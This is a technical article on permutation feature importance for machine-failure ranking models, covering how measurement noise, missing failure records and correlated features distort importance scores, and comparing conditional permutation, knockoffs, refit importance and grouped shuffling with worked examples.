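These results don't contradict Hooker and Mentch, because the features with inflated scores in their main simulation did affect the outcome. A method can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones and still rank the relevant ones in the wrong order. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also warn that they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance. With highly correlated features, a simple t-test produces too many false positives.

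Half of their conclusion also holds for recall@k. Suppose a row-wise model scores each machine by its true probability of failure given its features, and every shuffled combination of features can occur. If a feature has no conditional association with failure, shuffling it leaves every score unchanged, so a non-zero drop implies a conditional association. A zero drop doesn't rule out a conditional association, because shuffling a feature the model uses may not lower recall@2, as with age in the original model.

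## Noise in the measured features

When two sensors always agree, a model can split the weight between them in any way. Real sensor readings contain measurement noise, the random error between a recorded value and the quantity it stands for, so one split fits the data best. This noise can shift importance from a badly measured cause to a well-measured proxy, a feature that carries information about the cause without being the cause.

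### Wear and vibration

Suppose wear makes machines fail and also makes them vibrate, but the vibration does no harm. A company never observes wear, $W$, which has variance 1. It has an inspector's estimate, equal to $W$ plus noise of variance 1, and a vibration reading, equal to $W$ plus noise of variance 0.25. The two errors are independent of each other and of everything else. A linear model predicts a damage score that equals $W$ plus unrelated variation.

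With only one noisy feature, the main effect is attenuation, a flattening of the fitted slope. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, give the standard result. If the true slope is $\beta$, regression on the noisy values approaches $\lambda\beta$ instead, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

$\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true quantity, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. The ratio $\lambda$ is the feature's reliability. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes it as the share of observed variance that comes from the true signal. It is 0.5 for the inspector's estimate and 0.8 for vibration. Putting the flatter slope into the formula for the shuffling score, $2\beta^2\text{Var}(X)$, gives $2\lambda\beta^2\sigma_x^2$. Used alone, the inspector's estimate would score 1 and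 vibration 1.6, compared with 2 for an exact measurement of wear.

The inspector's estimate loses far more when both features are in the model. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, derive the best weights for two noisy measures of one hidden quantity. (Their application is online business, where clicks and page views stand in for a customer's underlying satisfaction.) With noise variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the weight on the first measure is

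$$\alpha_1 = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_W^2\,\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_W^2\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_W^2\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2},$$

and the weight on the second has $\sigma_1^2$ in place of $\sigma_2^2$ in the numerator. The weights are in inverse proportion to the noise variances:

| Feature | Noise variance | Weight | Shuffling score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's estimate of wear | 1 | 1/6 | 0.11 | 0.067 |
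| Vibration | 0.25 | 4/6 | 1.11 | 0.67 |

The inspector's direct measurement of wear, the cause, gets a tenth of the importance of the sensor's measurement of the symptom. If their noise levels were swapped, the scores would swap too, although wear would have the same effect on failures.

Conditional permutation does not change the ratio. With two normally distributed features and a linear model, it multiplies both scores by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.4, so both scores fall by 40%.

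### Noise in training and noise at evaluation

The weights of 1/6 and 4/6 are right for predicting from these two records. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) notes that attenuation can be ignored when the aim is to predict from the noisy measure. The drop in performance then correctly shows how much the model relies on each column, but not the roles of wear and vibration in the machines.

Noise that appears only at evaluation has a different effect. Such noise can arise if a sensor deteriorates after training, or if the company trains on careful workshop measurements and evaluates on quick field readings.

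To compare the cases on recall, suppose that each site has two machines, the more worn one fails, and the crew can inspect only one. If scores and wear are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the crew picks the right machine with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Shuffling across many such sites gives these results:

| Noise in the inspector's estimate | Recall@1, intact data | Drop for inspector's estimate | Drop for vibration |
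|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At evaluation only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| In training and at evaluation | 0.866 | 0.041 | 0.298 |
| In training only | 0.879 | 0.041 | 0.309 |

In the first two rows, the model learned from exact wear measurements and gives vibration no weight. Noise at evaluation can't move importance to vibration because the model doesn't change, but it halves the drop in recall@1 for the inspector's estimate. The drop shrinks because the noise lowers recall@1 before shuffling, while recall@1 after shuffling stays at 0.5. Importance measured by squared error would stay the same, since shuffling raises the error by 2 with or without the evaluation noise.

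In the last row, a company buys a perfect wear gauge and feeds its readings to the old model. The drop in recall@k for wear stays at 0.041 until the company retrains the model.

### Why a proxy seems to add information

Vibration adds a great deal to the model's predictions because the model has only the inspector's estimate of wear, which leaves part of the variation in wear uncontrolled. If the model had true wear, vibration would add nothing. The association between vibration and failure is real, but it is conditional on the recorded features, not on the quantities they stand for.

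Epidemiologists call the same problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days with temperature recorded only through people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the heat ratings reduced it to 0.33, which was still statistically significant, while controlling for actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to add information about deaths beyond the heat ratings.

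They also calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly find that a predictor adds information beyond a control variable:

| Sample size | True correlations | Error rate, reliability 0.8 | Error rate, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

(The correlations are between the control variable and the predictor, and between the control variable and the outcome.) Other things being equal, the error rate rises with sample size, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the association that the noisy control leaves behind. So a company can't solve the problem by collecting data from more machines with the same instruments. The error rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. It approaches 5% only when reliability is close to 0, where noise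 hides almost every association, or close to 1, where the control works well. Even at a reliability of 0.7 or 0.8, the error rate can be very high if the sample is large or the control variable has a strong influence.

Two noisy measures of a single quantity can also look like two separate causes. Westfall and Yarkoni found that both measures are statistically significant more than 65% of the time when their reliabilities are 0.8, the true correlation with the outcome is 0.5, and there are 300 observations. Likewise, non-zero drops for both the inspector's estimate and vibration don't show that wear and vibration each contribute to failure.

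These results come from regression, but they apply to feature importance because the correlations are the same. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* makes the related point that the same statistical test applies whether a noisy covariate is a confounder, a step on the causal path or a competing predictor.

A noisy control is still often better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) shows that adjusting for one is justified in several realistic settings, including some with additive noise. The result requires the error to be non-differential, meaning that it carries no information about the outcome once the true values are known. This condition fails, for example, when an inspector rates wear higher after hearing that a machine has broken down.

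The direction of the error is hard to guess when several variables are noisy. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) used three studies of cardiovascular risk factors to show that random error can make an association look weaker or stronger. *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) adds that noise in one variable can inflate the estimate for another that has no error. For example, a machine's age taken from an exact purchase record may still gain importance if it correlates with badly measured wear.

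### Evidence from random forests and other models

Jiang, Gradus and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Measurement Error in Random Forests Using Quantitative Bias Analysis*, studied errors in categorical predictors, using a US mental health survey and simulated data. They measured importance by the mean decrease in accuracy, the random-forest version of the shuffling test. Errors in the data used to build the forests distorted both performance and importance. In the simulations, where they knew the correct results, modeling the errors could recover those results.

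A broader simulation, *Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error*, measured permutation importance in generalized linear models, support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. It tuned each model separately for every dataset so that poor tuning would not be mistaken for an effect of noise. Measurement error generally reduced predictive performance and could significantly change the ranking of highly predictive features. These effects depended on both the model and the type of error, so the exact ratio of ten in the linear example won't hold for other models.

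One of those types, Berkson error, occurs when the recorded values vary less than the true ones, as *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) explains. For example, a company might record the site's average wear for every machine at a site. Shuffling wear within a site would then swap identical values, so recall@k would not drop even if actual wear determined which machines failed.

The stability of an importance score is a separate matter. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability index, $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation after small disturbances. In one version, the disturbance is a little noise added to the inputs. A model with weights of 1/6 and 4/6 could score very well on this index, because a little extra noise at evaluation would not change the weights it learned from noisy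 training data.

### Failures missing from the records

Noise in the labels affects recall@k differently from noise in the features. Suppose each failure enters the records with the same probability $c$, regardless of the machine's features or rank. The recorded failures at a site are then a random sample of the real ones, so the expected share of them in the top k equals the true recall. At the original five-machine site, recall@2 is 2/3. If the records contain only one of the three failures, recall@2 is 1, 1 or 0 depending on which one, and the average is still 2/3.

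The expected drop at each site is therefore also unchanged, but the average over sites can shift because the calculation excludes sites with no recorded failures. These are mostly sites that had few failures to begin with. With $c = 0.5$, a site with one failure is included half the time, and a site with three is included 87.5% of the time. Recall also varies more among the remaining sites.

Random omissions in the training labels need not change the ranking either. They multiply every machine's probability of a recorded failure by $c$, so a model that estimates those probabilities correctly still ranks the machines in the same order. Real models are trained on limited data and may be affected more. In simulations with mislabeled training data, *Supervised classification in the presence of misclassified training data* found that random forests were the most affected of the methods tested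 but remained the most accurate.

Omissions that depend on a feature can do much more damage. Suppose the company records a failure only if strong vibration has drawn attention to the machine, so that C's failure goes unrecorded. The relevant items are now A and B:

| Quantity | All failures recorded | C's failure missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@2, intact data | 0.667 | 1 |
| Drop in recall@2 for vibration | 0.267 | 0.6 |
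| Drop in recall@3 for age | 0.144 | 0 |

The model looks better than it is, vibration looks more than twice as important, and age seems irrelevant at k = 3. Collecting more data with the same gap in the records would appear to confirm these incorrect results.

False records have the opposite effect on vibration. If the company wrongly lists D as a fourth failure, recall@2 is 0.5 on the intact data and 0.4 after shuffling vibration, so the drop shrinks from 0.267 to 0.1.

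Wrong labels strengthened associations in one genetic study. *The Contributions of Multiple Polygenic Scores in Predicting Liability* used scores based on many genetic variants to predict depression and alcohol use disorder. When the analysis stopped excluding people according to their status for the other disorder, the associations grew and their confidence intervals narrowed, probably because the data now included people with both disorders, who tend to be more severely affected. The models had become better at predicting something other than the intended outcome.

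### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is to measure the noisy feature several times and retrain on the average. Averaging four independent inspections reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the same as for vibration, and both features then score 0.49. Entering the four estimates as separate columns would give each a score of only 0.049, so the analyst would have to shuffle them together to measure their combined importance. Repetition works only if wear stays the same between inspections and the errors are independent. Averaging won't remove the error if an inspector always overestimates wear on rusty machines.

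The correlation between two repeated readings of a feature also estimates its reliability, $\lambda$, if their errors are independent and have equal variance. A company can save money by repeating the measurement on only some machines, as *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* recommends for medical studies. The paper warns against correcting only the variable of interest, because noise in the confounders can bias the result in either direction. An analyst can use a reliability estimate from another study only if both studies measured the variable in the same way.

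Knowing a feature's reliability is not enough to correct its importance. A common correction, regression calibration, replaces each recorded value with the expected true value given that record. For the inspector's estimate, this halves every deviation from the mean. A linear model retrained on these values would double the feature's weight, so the shuffling score would still be 0.11.

The company could learn more from a validation sample by dismantling a random selection of machines, measuring their wear exactly, and comparing the results with the inspector's estimates. This would directly show the form of the error, including any link to the outcome. The analyst could also fit a model using true wear on those machines, although the sample may be too small to estimate the drop in recall@k precisely.

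Another approach is to model wear as a hidden quantity behind both records. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this approach with two personality questionnaires that 604 people had completed. Three traits in one questionnaire were supposed to be essentially the same as three in the other. In ordinary regression, both versions of a trait often independently predicted people's behavior, but they almost never did in the hidden-variable model. When each quantity has been measured only once, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

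Hidden-variable models depend on assumptions about the errors, including whether they are correlated. Hot weather, for instance, might raise both the vibration reading and the inspector's estimate. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) tested a correction of this kind in simulations where some errors were correlated. With 1,000 observations, it reduced the bias in an estimated effect from 0.119 to 0.023, but only to 0.037 if the measurement model left out the correlations. With 5,000 observations, the biases were 0.009 and 0.027, so the larger sample helped the misspecified model much less.

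A model that better recovers the true relationship doesn't necessarily rank better. McCoy and colleagues built a tree-based model that treats the true feature values as unknown and assumes a known noise variance. In their simulations with five noisy features, it predicted about as well as the standard version on new noisy data, and better on true values. The standard model learns to predict from noisy readings, which the company will also have when it makes future rankings. The company might therefore keep its standard model for ranking and use one that accounts for noise to study wear.

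An analyst who only wants to know how much the ranking model relies on information about wear can shuffle both columns with the same permutation. The joint score is 1.67, compared with 2 for an exact measurement. This method needs no noise estimates, but the analyst has to know which features measure wear.

An analyst can test how fragile an importance ranking is by adding simulated noise to one feature, retraining the model and repeating the shuffling test. Retraining matters because noise added only at evaluation would leave the old weights in place. In the wear example, adding noise of variance 0.75 to the vibration readings makes the two features equally important, and adding more puts the inspector's estimate first.

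Simulation can add noise to the data but can't remove it, so estimating what noise-free data would show requires extrapolation. SIMEX, one of the methods in *Mind the Gap*, adds increasing amounts of noise, refits the model each time and extends the resulting curve back to zero noise. It requires the error variance, and a variant for categorical features requires the rates at which each category is mistaken for another. The estimate also depends on the curve that the analyst chooses. In *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error*, Nab and Groenwold (2021) favor regression calibration over SIMEX for sensitivity analyses of an association, but that advice doesn't help with the permutation importance of a single feature, because calibration leaves it unchanged.

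## Conditional permutation and other remedies

An ordinary shuffle of vibration breaks both its link to failures and its links to the other features, and either change can lower recall@k. Conditional permutation is meant to break only the link to failures. It gives each machine a vibration reading typical of machines with the same values on all the other features.

### What a feature adds once the others are known

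Let $X_j$ be the feature under test and $X_{-j}$ all the others. The analyst draws a new value $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$, without looking at the outcome, and rescores the lists:

$$\text{conditional drop}_j = R(f, D) - \mathbb{E}\big[R(f, \tilde D_j)\big], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim p(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

Here $\tilde D_j$ is the dataset with the new values in column $j$. The ordinary drop measures how much the model relies on vibration as an input, while the conditional drop measures only its reliance on the part of vibration that the other features can't predict.

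*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced conditional permutation with an example from hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. The correlation disappears among patients who are equally ill. If a model already includes how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions, but an ordinary shuffle could still give the complication rate a high importance score.

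Which question is better depends on the decision. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) gives the example of a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease and can use only one. If the test will be used alone, the company should pick the one with the strongest association with the disease. If doctors will use it alongside an established test, the company should pick the one that adds the most to the established test.

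The second case calls for conditioning on a chosen set of features instead of all of them, which Ewald and colleagues call relative feature importance. The score is the ordinary drop if the set is empty and the conditional drop if it contains all the other features. A maintenance company could condition on age and running hours, which it already records, to find out what vibration adds to them. However, the shuffle then breaks the links between vibration and every feature outside the set. A non-zero score implies that vibration is associated with the outcome given the set only if vibration is independent of those outside features once the set and the outcome are known.

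### Shuffling within cells

The original procedure works on random forests. Debeer and Strobl describe two steps, after which the shuffle itself is simple:

1. Test the association between the feature and each of the others, and keep those for which 1 minus the p-value exceeds a threshold $s$.
2. For each tree, collect all the points at which it splits the kept features. Extend each split across the whole feature space, so that the splits form a grid.
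3. Shuffle the feature within each cell of the grid, using only cases left out of that tree's training, and measure the loss of accuracy.

The threshold controls how conditional the result is. At $s = 1$ the procedure conditions on no features and becomes an ordinary shuffle, while at a low threshold it conditions on nearly all of them. Debeer and Strobl advise against always conditioning on every feature, because the cells would become so small that shuffling would hardly change the data. P-values depend on sample size, so the same threshold selects more features to condition on in a larger dataset.

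For other ranking models, the analyst has to define the cells. At the five-machine site, the only other feature is age:

| Machines that may exchange readings | Permutations | Drop in recall@2 for vibration |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 120 | 0.267 |
| A, B and E (ages 1–2); C and D (ages 3–4) | 12 | 0.222 |
| A and E only (both age 1) | 2 | 0.167 |

The drop shrinks as the cells get narrower because fewer machines can exchange vibration readings, not because age replaces vibration. In the last row, B, C and D have no other machine of the same age to exchange with, so they keep their own readings.

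Pooling machines of the same age from several sites would put more machines in each cell, but it is safe only if machines with the same other features have the same distribution of readings at every site. Otherwise, pooling can carry one site's sensor offset to other sites, as shuffling all rows does. For recall@k, each cell should therefore normally contain machines from only one site. If a whole site shares a feature, such as climate, the analyst can swap that feature's values between otherwise similar sites, giving every machine at a site the same new value.

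Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that cells defined by many features must be large to contain enough cases, so shuffling within them can still require substantial extrapolation.

### Shuffling residuals

A regression can replace the cells. The analyst predicts vibration from the other features and computes each machine's residual, which is its actual reading minus the prediction. The analyst then shuffles the residuals among the machines and adds each machine's new residual to its own prediction.

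Suppose the company finds that predicted vibration is 1 + 0.5 × age. Machine A's prediction is 1.5 and its residual is 3.5, while D's prediction is 2.5 and its residual is −1.5. If they exchange residuals, A's new reading is 0 and D's is 6. If A and E exchange residuals, they swap readings, because they are the same age.

If the analyst shuffles residuals only within a site, a sensor offset that the whole site shares does no harm, because every machine's residual includes the same offset before and after the shuffle.

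The method assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, call this assumption restrictive in general, although it holds when the features are jointly normal. It fails if readings vary more on old machines than on new ones, because the new machines then receive residuals that are far too large.

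### Normal scores

The new readings of 0 and 6 show another weakness. The site's real readings run from 1 to 5, and a running machine is unlikely to have no vibration at all. Borgonovo and colleagues address this by shuffling residuals on a transformed scale:

1. Rank each feature's values and replace them with the matching quantiles of a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, for example, and the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96.
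2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert each result back to the original reading at the same quantile.

The new values always stay within the range of the recorded ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they become jointly normal after a transformation like the one in step 1. For a ranking model, the analyst can apply step 1 to all sites together and still shuffle the residuals within each site. This preserves a site-wide offset only approximately, because the transformation stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

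Borgonovo and colleagues tested the method on the ten-feature simulation that Hooker and Mentch used to study extrapolation. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score was 0.033 for each of them and 0.176 for each of the three uncorrelated features with the same coefficient. Over 50 repetitions, the scores from linear models and neural networks were close to the correct values, while those from random forests varied more.

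The method made a far larger difference for a linear regression with interaction terms on Boston housing data. An ordinary shuffle gave the variable for large residential plots a score of about 220, although the variance of house prices was only 84. The new method gave it 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the inflated score to extrapolation, which is plausible for a score so much larger than the variance of the outcome. But part of the drop comes from measuring something different, since a conditional score leaves out any information the other features can supply. For a random forest on the same data, restricting the shuffle changed the scores much less.

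### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of all the features at once, which the analyst creates without using the outcome. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) notes that this is stricter than the requirement for conditional permutation, which only has to reproduce one feature's distribution given the others.

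Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. An analyst can also use them to measure importance by replacing one column with its knockoff and computing the drop. Borgonovo and colleagues do this after the same normal transformation.

The size of this drop depends on how the analyst builds the knockoffs. An exact copy of the data satisfies the swap rule, but replacing a column with its copy never changes recall@k. Useful knockoffs therefore have to differ from the original as much as the rule allows. On the Boston data, the knockoff version gave the plot-size variable a score of 54, compared with 0.72 from shuffling residuals.

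Knockoffs also have to preserve patterns shared by rows in the same query. Software that generates each row separately will lose any pattern that the machines at a site share, unless the other features already capture it. When the pattern would be lost, the analyst has to either model the site's whole list together or add site-level features to the model that generates the knockoffs.

### What a non-zero conditional drop implies

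Ewald and colleagues state that a non-zero conditional score always implies a conditional association between the feature and the outcome. The implication holds even if the model is poor or the features are dependent. The argument also works for recall@k if we apply it to whole lists. For one site, let $X$ be the column of vibration readings, $Z$ all other features of the site's machines, and $Y$ the record of which machines failed.

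1. Suppose that vibration carries no information about the failures once $Z$ is known. Then $p(x \mid z, y) = p(x \mid z)$, and the real data have the distribution $p(x \mid z)\,p(z, y)$.
2. The analyst draws the replacement column from $p(x \mid z)$ without using $Y$. The replaced data therefore also have the distribution $p(x \mid z)\,p(z, y)$.
3. Recall@k for a fixed model is a function of $X$, $Z$ and $Y$. Since the real and replaced data have the same distribution, recall@k has the same expected value on both, and the expected drop is zero.
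4. So if the expected drop is not zero, the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument does not depend on the metric, so it also applies to NDCG and AUC. It holds for negative drops and for models that score the whole list jointly. It concerns the expected drop, so the analyst still needs an interval to rule out sampling error.

Step 2 requires the replacement column to follow the distribution of the whole column at a site. Drawing each machine's reading separately, based on its age and running hours, achieves this only if the readings at a site are independent given those features. They are not independent if they share a sensor offset. Separate draws would then give machines at the same site different offsets, which could lower recall@k even if vibration had no link to failure.

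Shuffling within a site needs a weaker condition, which is that every permitted rearrangement of the readings was equally likely given the other features. A shared offset doesn't violate this condition, but a cell that mixes ages 1 and 2 does if vibration changes between those ages.

The conclusion is also about the whole site. If one machine shakes its neighbor until the neighbor fails, the column of vibration readings is associated with the failures even though no machine's own vibration predicts its own failure. To draw a conclusion about individual machines, the analyst has to assume that machines don't affect each other in this way.

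A conditional drop of zero proves less than a nonzero one, for the same reasons as an ordinary drop of zero. The model may have missed the association, or it may use the feature without moving any relevant item across position k, as with age at k = 2.

Ewald and colleagues show that a zero score implies no conditional association when the metric is cross-entropy loss and the model is the best possible under that loss. The conclusion is weaker for squared error, where Du and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor's score is zero exactly when the feature does not change the average outcome given the other features. The feature could still affect how widely the outcome varies.

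### The discount for correlated features

For a linear model, the conditional score has a simple relation to the ordinary one. Suppose the true relationship is linear, so that the error $e$ averages zero whatever the features are. Replacing $X_j$ with $\tilde X_j$ changes the error to $e + \beta_j(X_j - \tilde X_j)$. The cross term averages zero, as in an ordinary shuffle, so the expected squared error rises by

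$$\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \tilde X_j)^2\big] = 2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

The equality holds because $X_j$ and $\tilde X_j$ are independent draws from the same distribution once $X_{-j}$ is known. The ordinary score is $2\beta_j^2\text{Var}(X_j)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{conditional score}}{\text{ordinary score}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})\big]}{\text{Var}(X_j)},$$

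which is the share of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain. For two jointly normal features with correlation $\rho$, the share is $1 - \rho^2$, or 75% at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

An example from Burk and colleagues comes close to these predictions. They simulated 5,000 rows in which the outcome was $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own. They then trained random forests and measured importance by squared error. The theoretical scores below assume that each feature has a variance of 1:

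| Feature | Ordinary score, theory | Ordinary score, forest | Conditional score, theory | Knockoff score, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.004 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.000 |

With knockoffs, the false importance of $x_2$ almost disappears, and the score for $x_1$ falls by more than half.

Zhu and Apley object to this discount. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and coefficients of 1, and an independent third feature has a coefficient of 0.3, all with variance 1. The conditional scores are 0.04 for each of the first two and 0.18 for the third, so the feature with the smallest coefficient appears more than four times as important as either of the others. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimation just as serious as extrapolation, especially if someone might later control the correlated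 features separately.

Du and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one feature is the square of another and the outcome depends only on the square. Suppose machines fail when their temperature is far from normal in either direction, and the model receives both the deviation and its square. The square adds no information to the deviation, because the model can calculate the square from it. The deviation adds only its sign to the square, which doesn't affect whether a machine fails. Both conditional scores are therefore zero, even though the two features together contain all the predictive information.

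Defenders of the conditional score reply that it correctly measures something different, a feature's unique contribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. An analyst who wants to know what each one contributes uniquely should discount both, but not one who only wants to know which features are useful predictors. Du and colleagues likewise consider the conditional score suitable for deciding which features to select or acquire, but not for describing which features carry a model's signal.

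The reply is right about single features, but a chart of conditional scores can still mislead. Two duplicate sensors each have a conditional drop of zero, which shows that the company could remove either one if it kept the other, but not that it could remove both.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* presented the conditional score as a better reflection of each variable's true impact. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) later found that strongly predictive but uncorrelated variables could receive higher conditional scores than equally strong correlated ones, and described this as inconsistent with the model that generated the data. The discount in the formula above predicts such a gap, but it does not explain why the scores for the uncorrelated variables were also highly variable in the same simulation.

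Zhu and Apley propose an alternative that adds up the effects of many small changes to a feature, each made close to real data to avoid extrapolation. For a linear model, it gives $\beta_j^2\text{Var}(X_j)$ however correlated the features are. However, it measures changes in predictions without using the record of which machines failed, so it can't be expressed as a drop in recall@k.

### Errors in the replacement values

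The analyst has to estimate the distribution of each feature given the others, and the estimate can underfit or overfit. If a regression misses a real dependence, the replaced rows contain unrealistic combinations and the score moves back toward the ordinary permutation score. If the regression memorizes each reading, the residuals are close to zero, every machine gets back nearly its own reading, and the drop disappears. Fitting the regression on data outside the held-out queries guards against memorization. To check for unrealistic combinations, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish real rows from replaced ones. If it succeeds on new rows, the replacement values are not realistic enough.

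An irrelevant feature correctly scores near zero if either the model or the set of replacement values is good. *Semi-knockoffs* calls this property double robustness. If the model gives the feature no weight, poor replacement values don't matter. If the replacement values have the right distribution, the proof above applies even to a poor model. Double robustness does not cover the size of a relevant feature's score.

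Even with good replacement values, a standard t-test is not valid when a feature is irrelevant and the model barely uses it. Replacing the feature then hardly changes any prediction, so the average change and its standard error shrink toward zero together. *Semi-knockoffs* avoids this by comparing two versions of the data, one with the feature replaced by values predicted from the other features, and one with values predicted from the other features and the outcome. If the feature has no conditional association with the outcome, the two versions have the same distribution, so a sign test or a rank test on the paired losses is valid. For recall@k, the natural pairs would be the two recall values for each query.

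Burk and colleagues' R package, xplainfi, can generate replacement values using a normal distribution, decision trees, adversarial random forests (which handle both numbers and categories) or knockoffs. An analyst can draw values from the package and compute recall@k in a separate loop. Debeer and Strobl's package, permimp, shuffles within cells faster than the original software but works only for tree-based models. The Python package fippy covers ordinary, conditional and relative importance.

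### Retraining without the feature

Refit importance compares the model with one trained without the feature, so it avoids artificial values. Statisticians also call it LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

Du and colleagues prove that, under squared error and with ideal models, refit importance is exactly half the conditional score. Without the feature, the best model predicts the average of the full model's predictions over the values the feature might have had. Its extra squared error is the variance of the full model's prediction around that average. Conditional permutation instead compares the full model's prediction for the real value with its prediction for another random value. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

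The factor of one half doesn't apply to recall@k. Suppose vibration and age are unrelated, so an ordinary within-site shuffle of vibration is already conditional. The conditional drop in recall@2 at the five-machine site is 0.267, as before. If a retrained model ranks the machines by age, oldest first, refit importance is 0.333, the same as the drop from masking vibration.

Non-zero refit importance also supports a weaker conclusion than a non-zero conditional drop. According to Ewald and colleagues, it implies a conditional association only if both models are the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy. They trained a random forest with default settings on 731 days of bicycle rentals and concluded from its refit scores that six features, including temperature and wind speed, were conditionally associated with rentals. The conclusion is plausible, but a default forest may not be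 the best possible model. Two training runs can also differ by chance, which can make a useless feature look helpful or harmful.

The main obstacle is computing time, because a model with 1,000 features needs 1,000 retrainings. At Pinterest, Arun and colleagues report that retraining usually takes days for each set of features, while adding one more shuffle to a run on 3 million examples takes 41 seconds. They therefore use shuffling to choose candidates and retrain only for the most promising sets. For one ranking model, they retrained without eight features that had looked unimportant. In a three-week live test, the user actions they tracked did not fall significantly, and the new model had 29.9% fewer trainable parameters. This result answers whether the company can remove the features, which shuffling the old model could not do.

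### Five features and four tests

Ewald and colleagues' simulation with five features, which showed how a linear model can acquire a spurious term, also compares these methods. Only $X_4$ and $X_5$ affect the outcome directly, $X_3$ is closely correlated with $X_4$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are irrelevant near-copies of each other. The results for the linear model were as follows:

| Test | Features it marked as important |
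|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |
| Conditional permutation | $X_5$ |
| Retraining without the feature | $X_5$ |
| Training on the feature alone | $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |

Training on one feature at a time found exactly the features that are unconditionally associated with the outcome. Neither conditional permutation nor retraining assigned false importance to $X_1$ and $X_2$. Conditional permutation replaces $X_1$ with a value that matches $X_2$ almost exactly, so the spurious term, $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, stays very close to zero.

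Ewald and colleagues treat $X_5$ as the only feature with a conditional association, but under their own formula $X_4$ has a very small one too, because the outcome depends directly on $X_4$ and $X_3$ doesn't determine $X_4$ exactly. Applying the conditional score to the true formula gives 0.04 for $X_4$ and 4.02 for $X_5$, so a bar for $X_4$ would be 1% as long as the one for $X_5$. This is an example of Zhu and Apley's objection. $X_4$ has as large a coefficient as $X_5$, but its bar would be nearly invisible because $X_3$ is almost a substitute for it.

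### Shuffling features as a group

Grouped shuffling, which restored the importance of the duplicate sensors, measures how much a model relies on several features together. For recall@k, the analyst should normally shuffle the whole group with one permutation within each site, because shuffling each feature separately would also break the correlations between them.

Arun and colleagues' results show why single-feature scores can't replace this test. When they shuffled each of the 189 seemingly harmless groups alone, AUC for closeups rose slightly in most cases, and the changes added up to +6.554%. Shuffling all 189 together raised AUC by only 3.084%.

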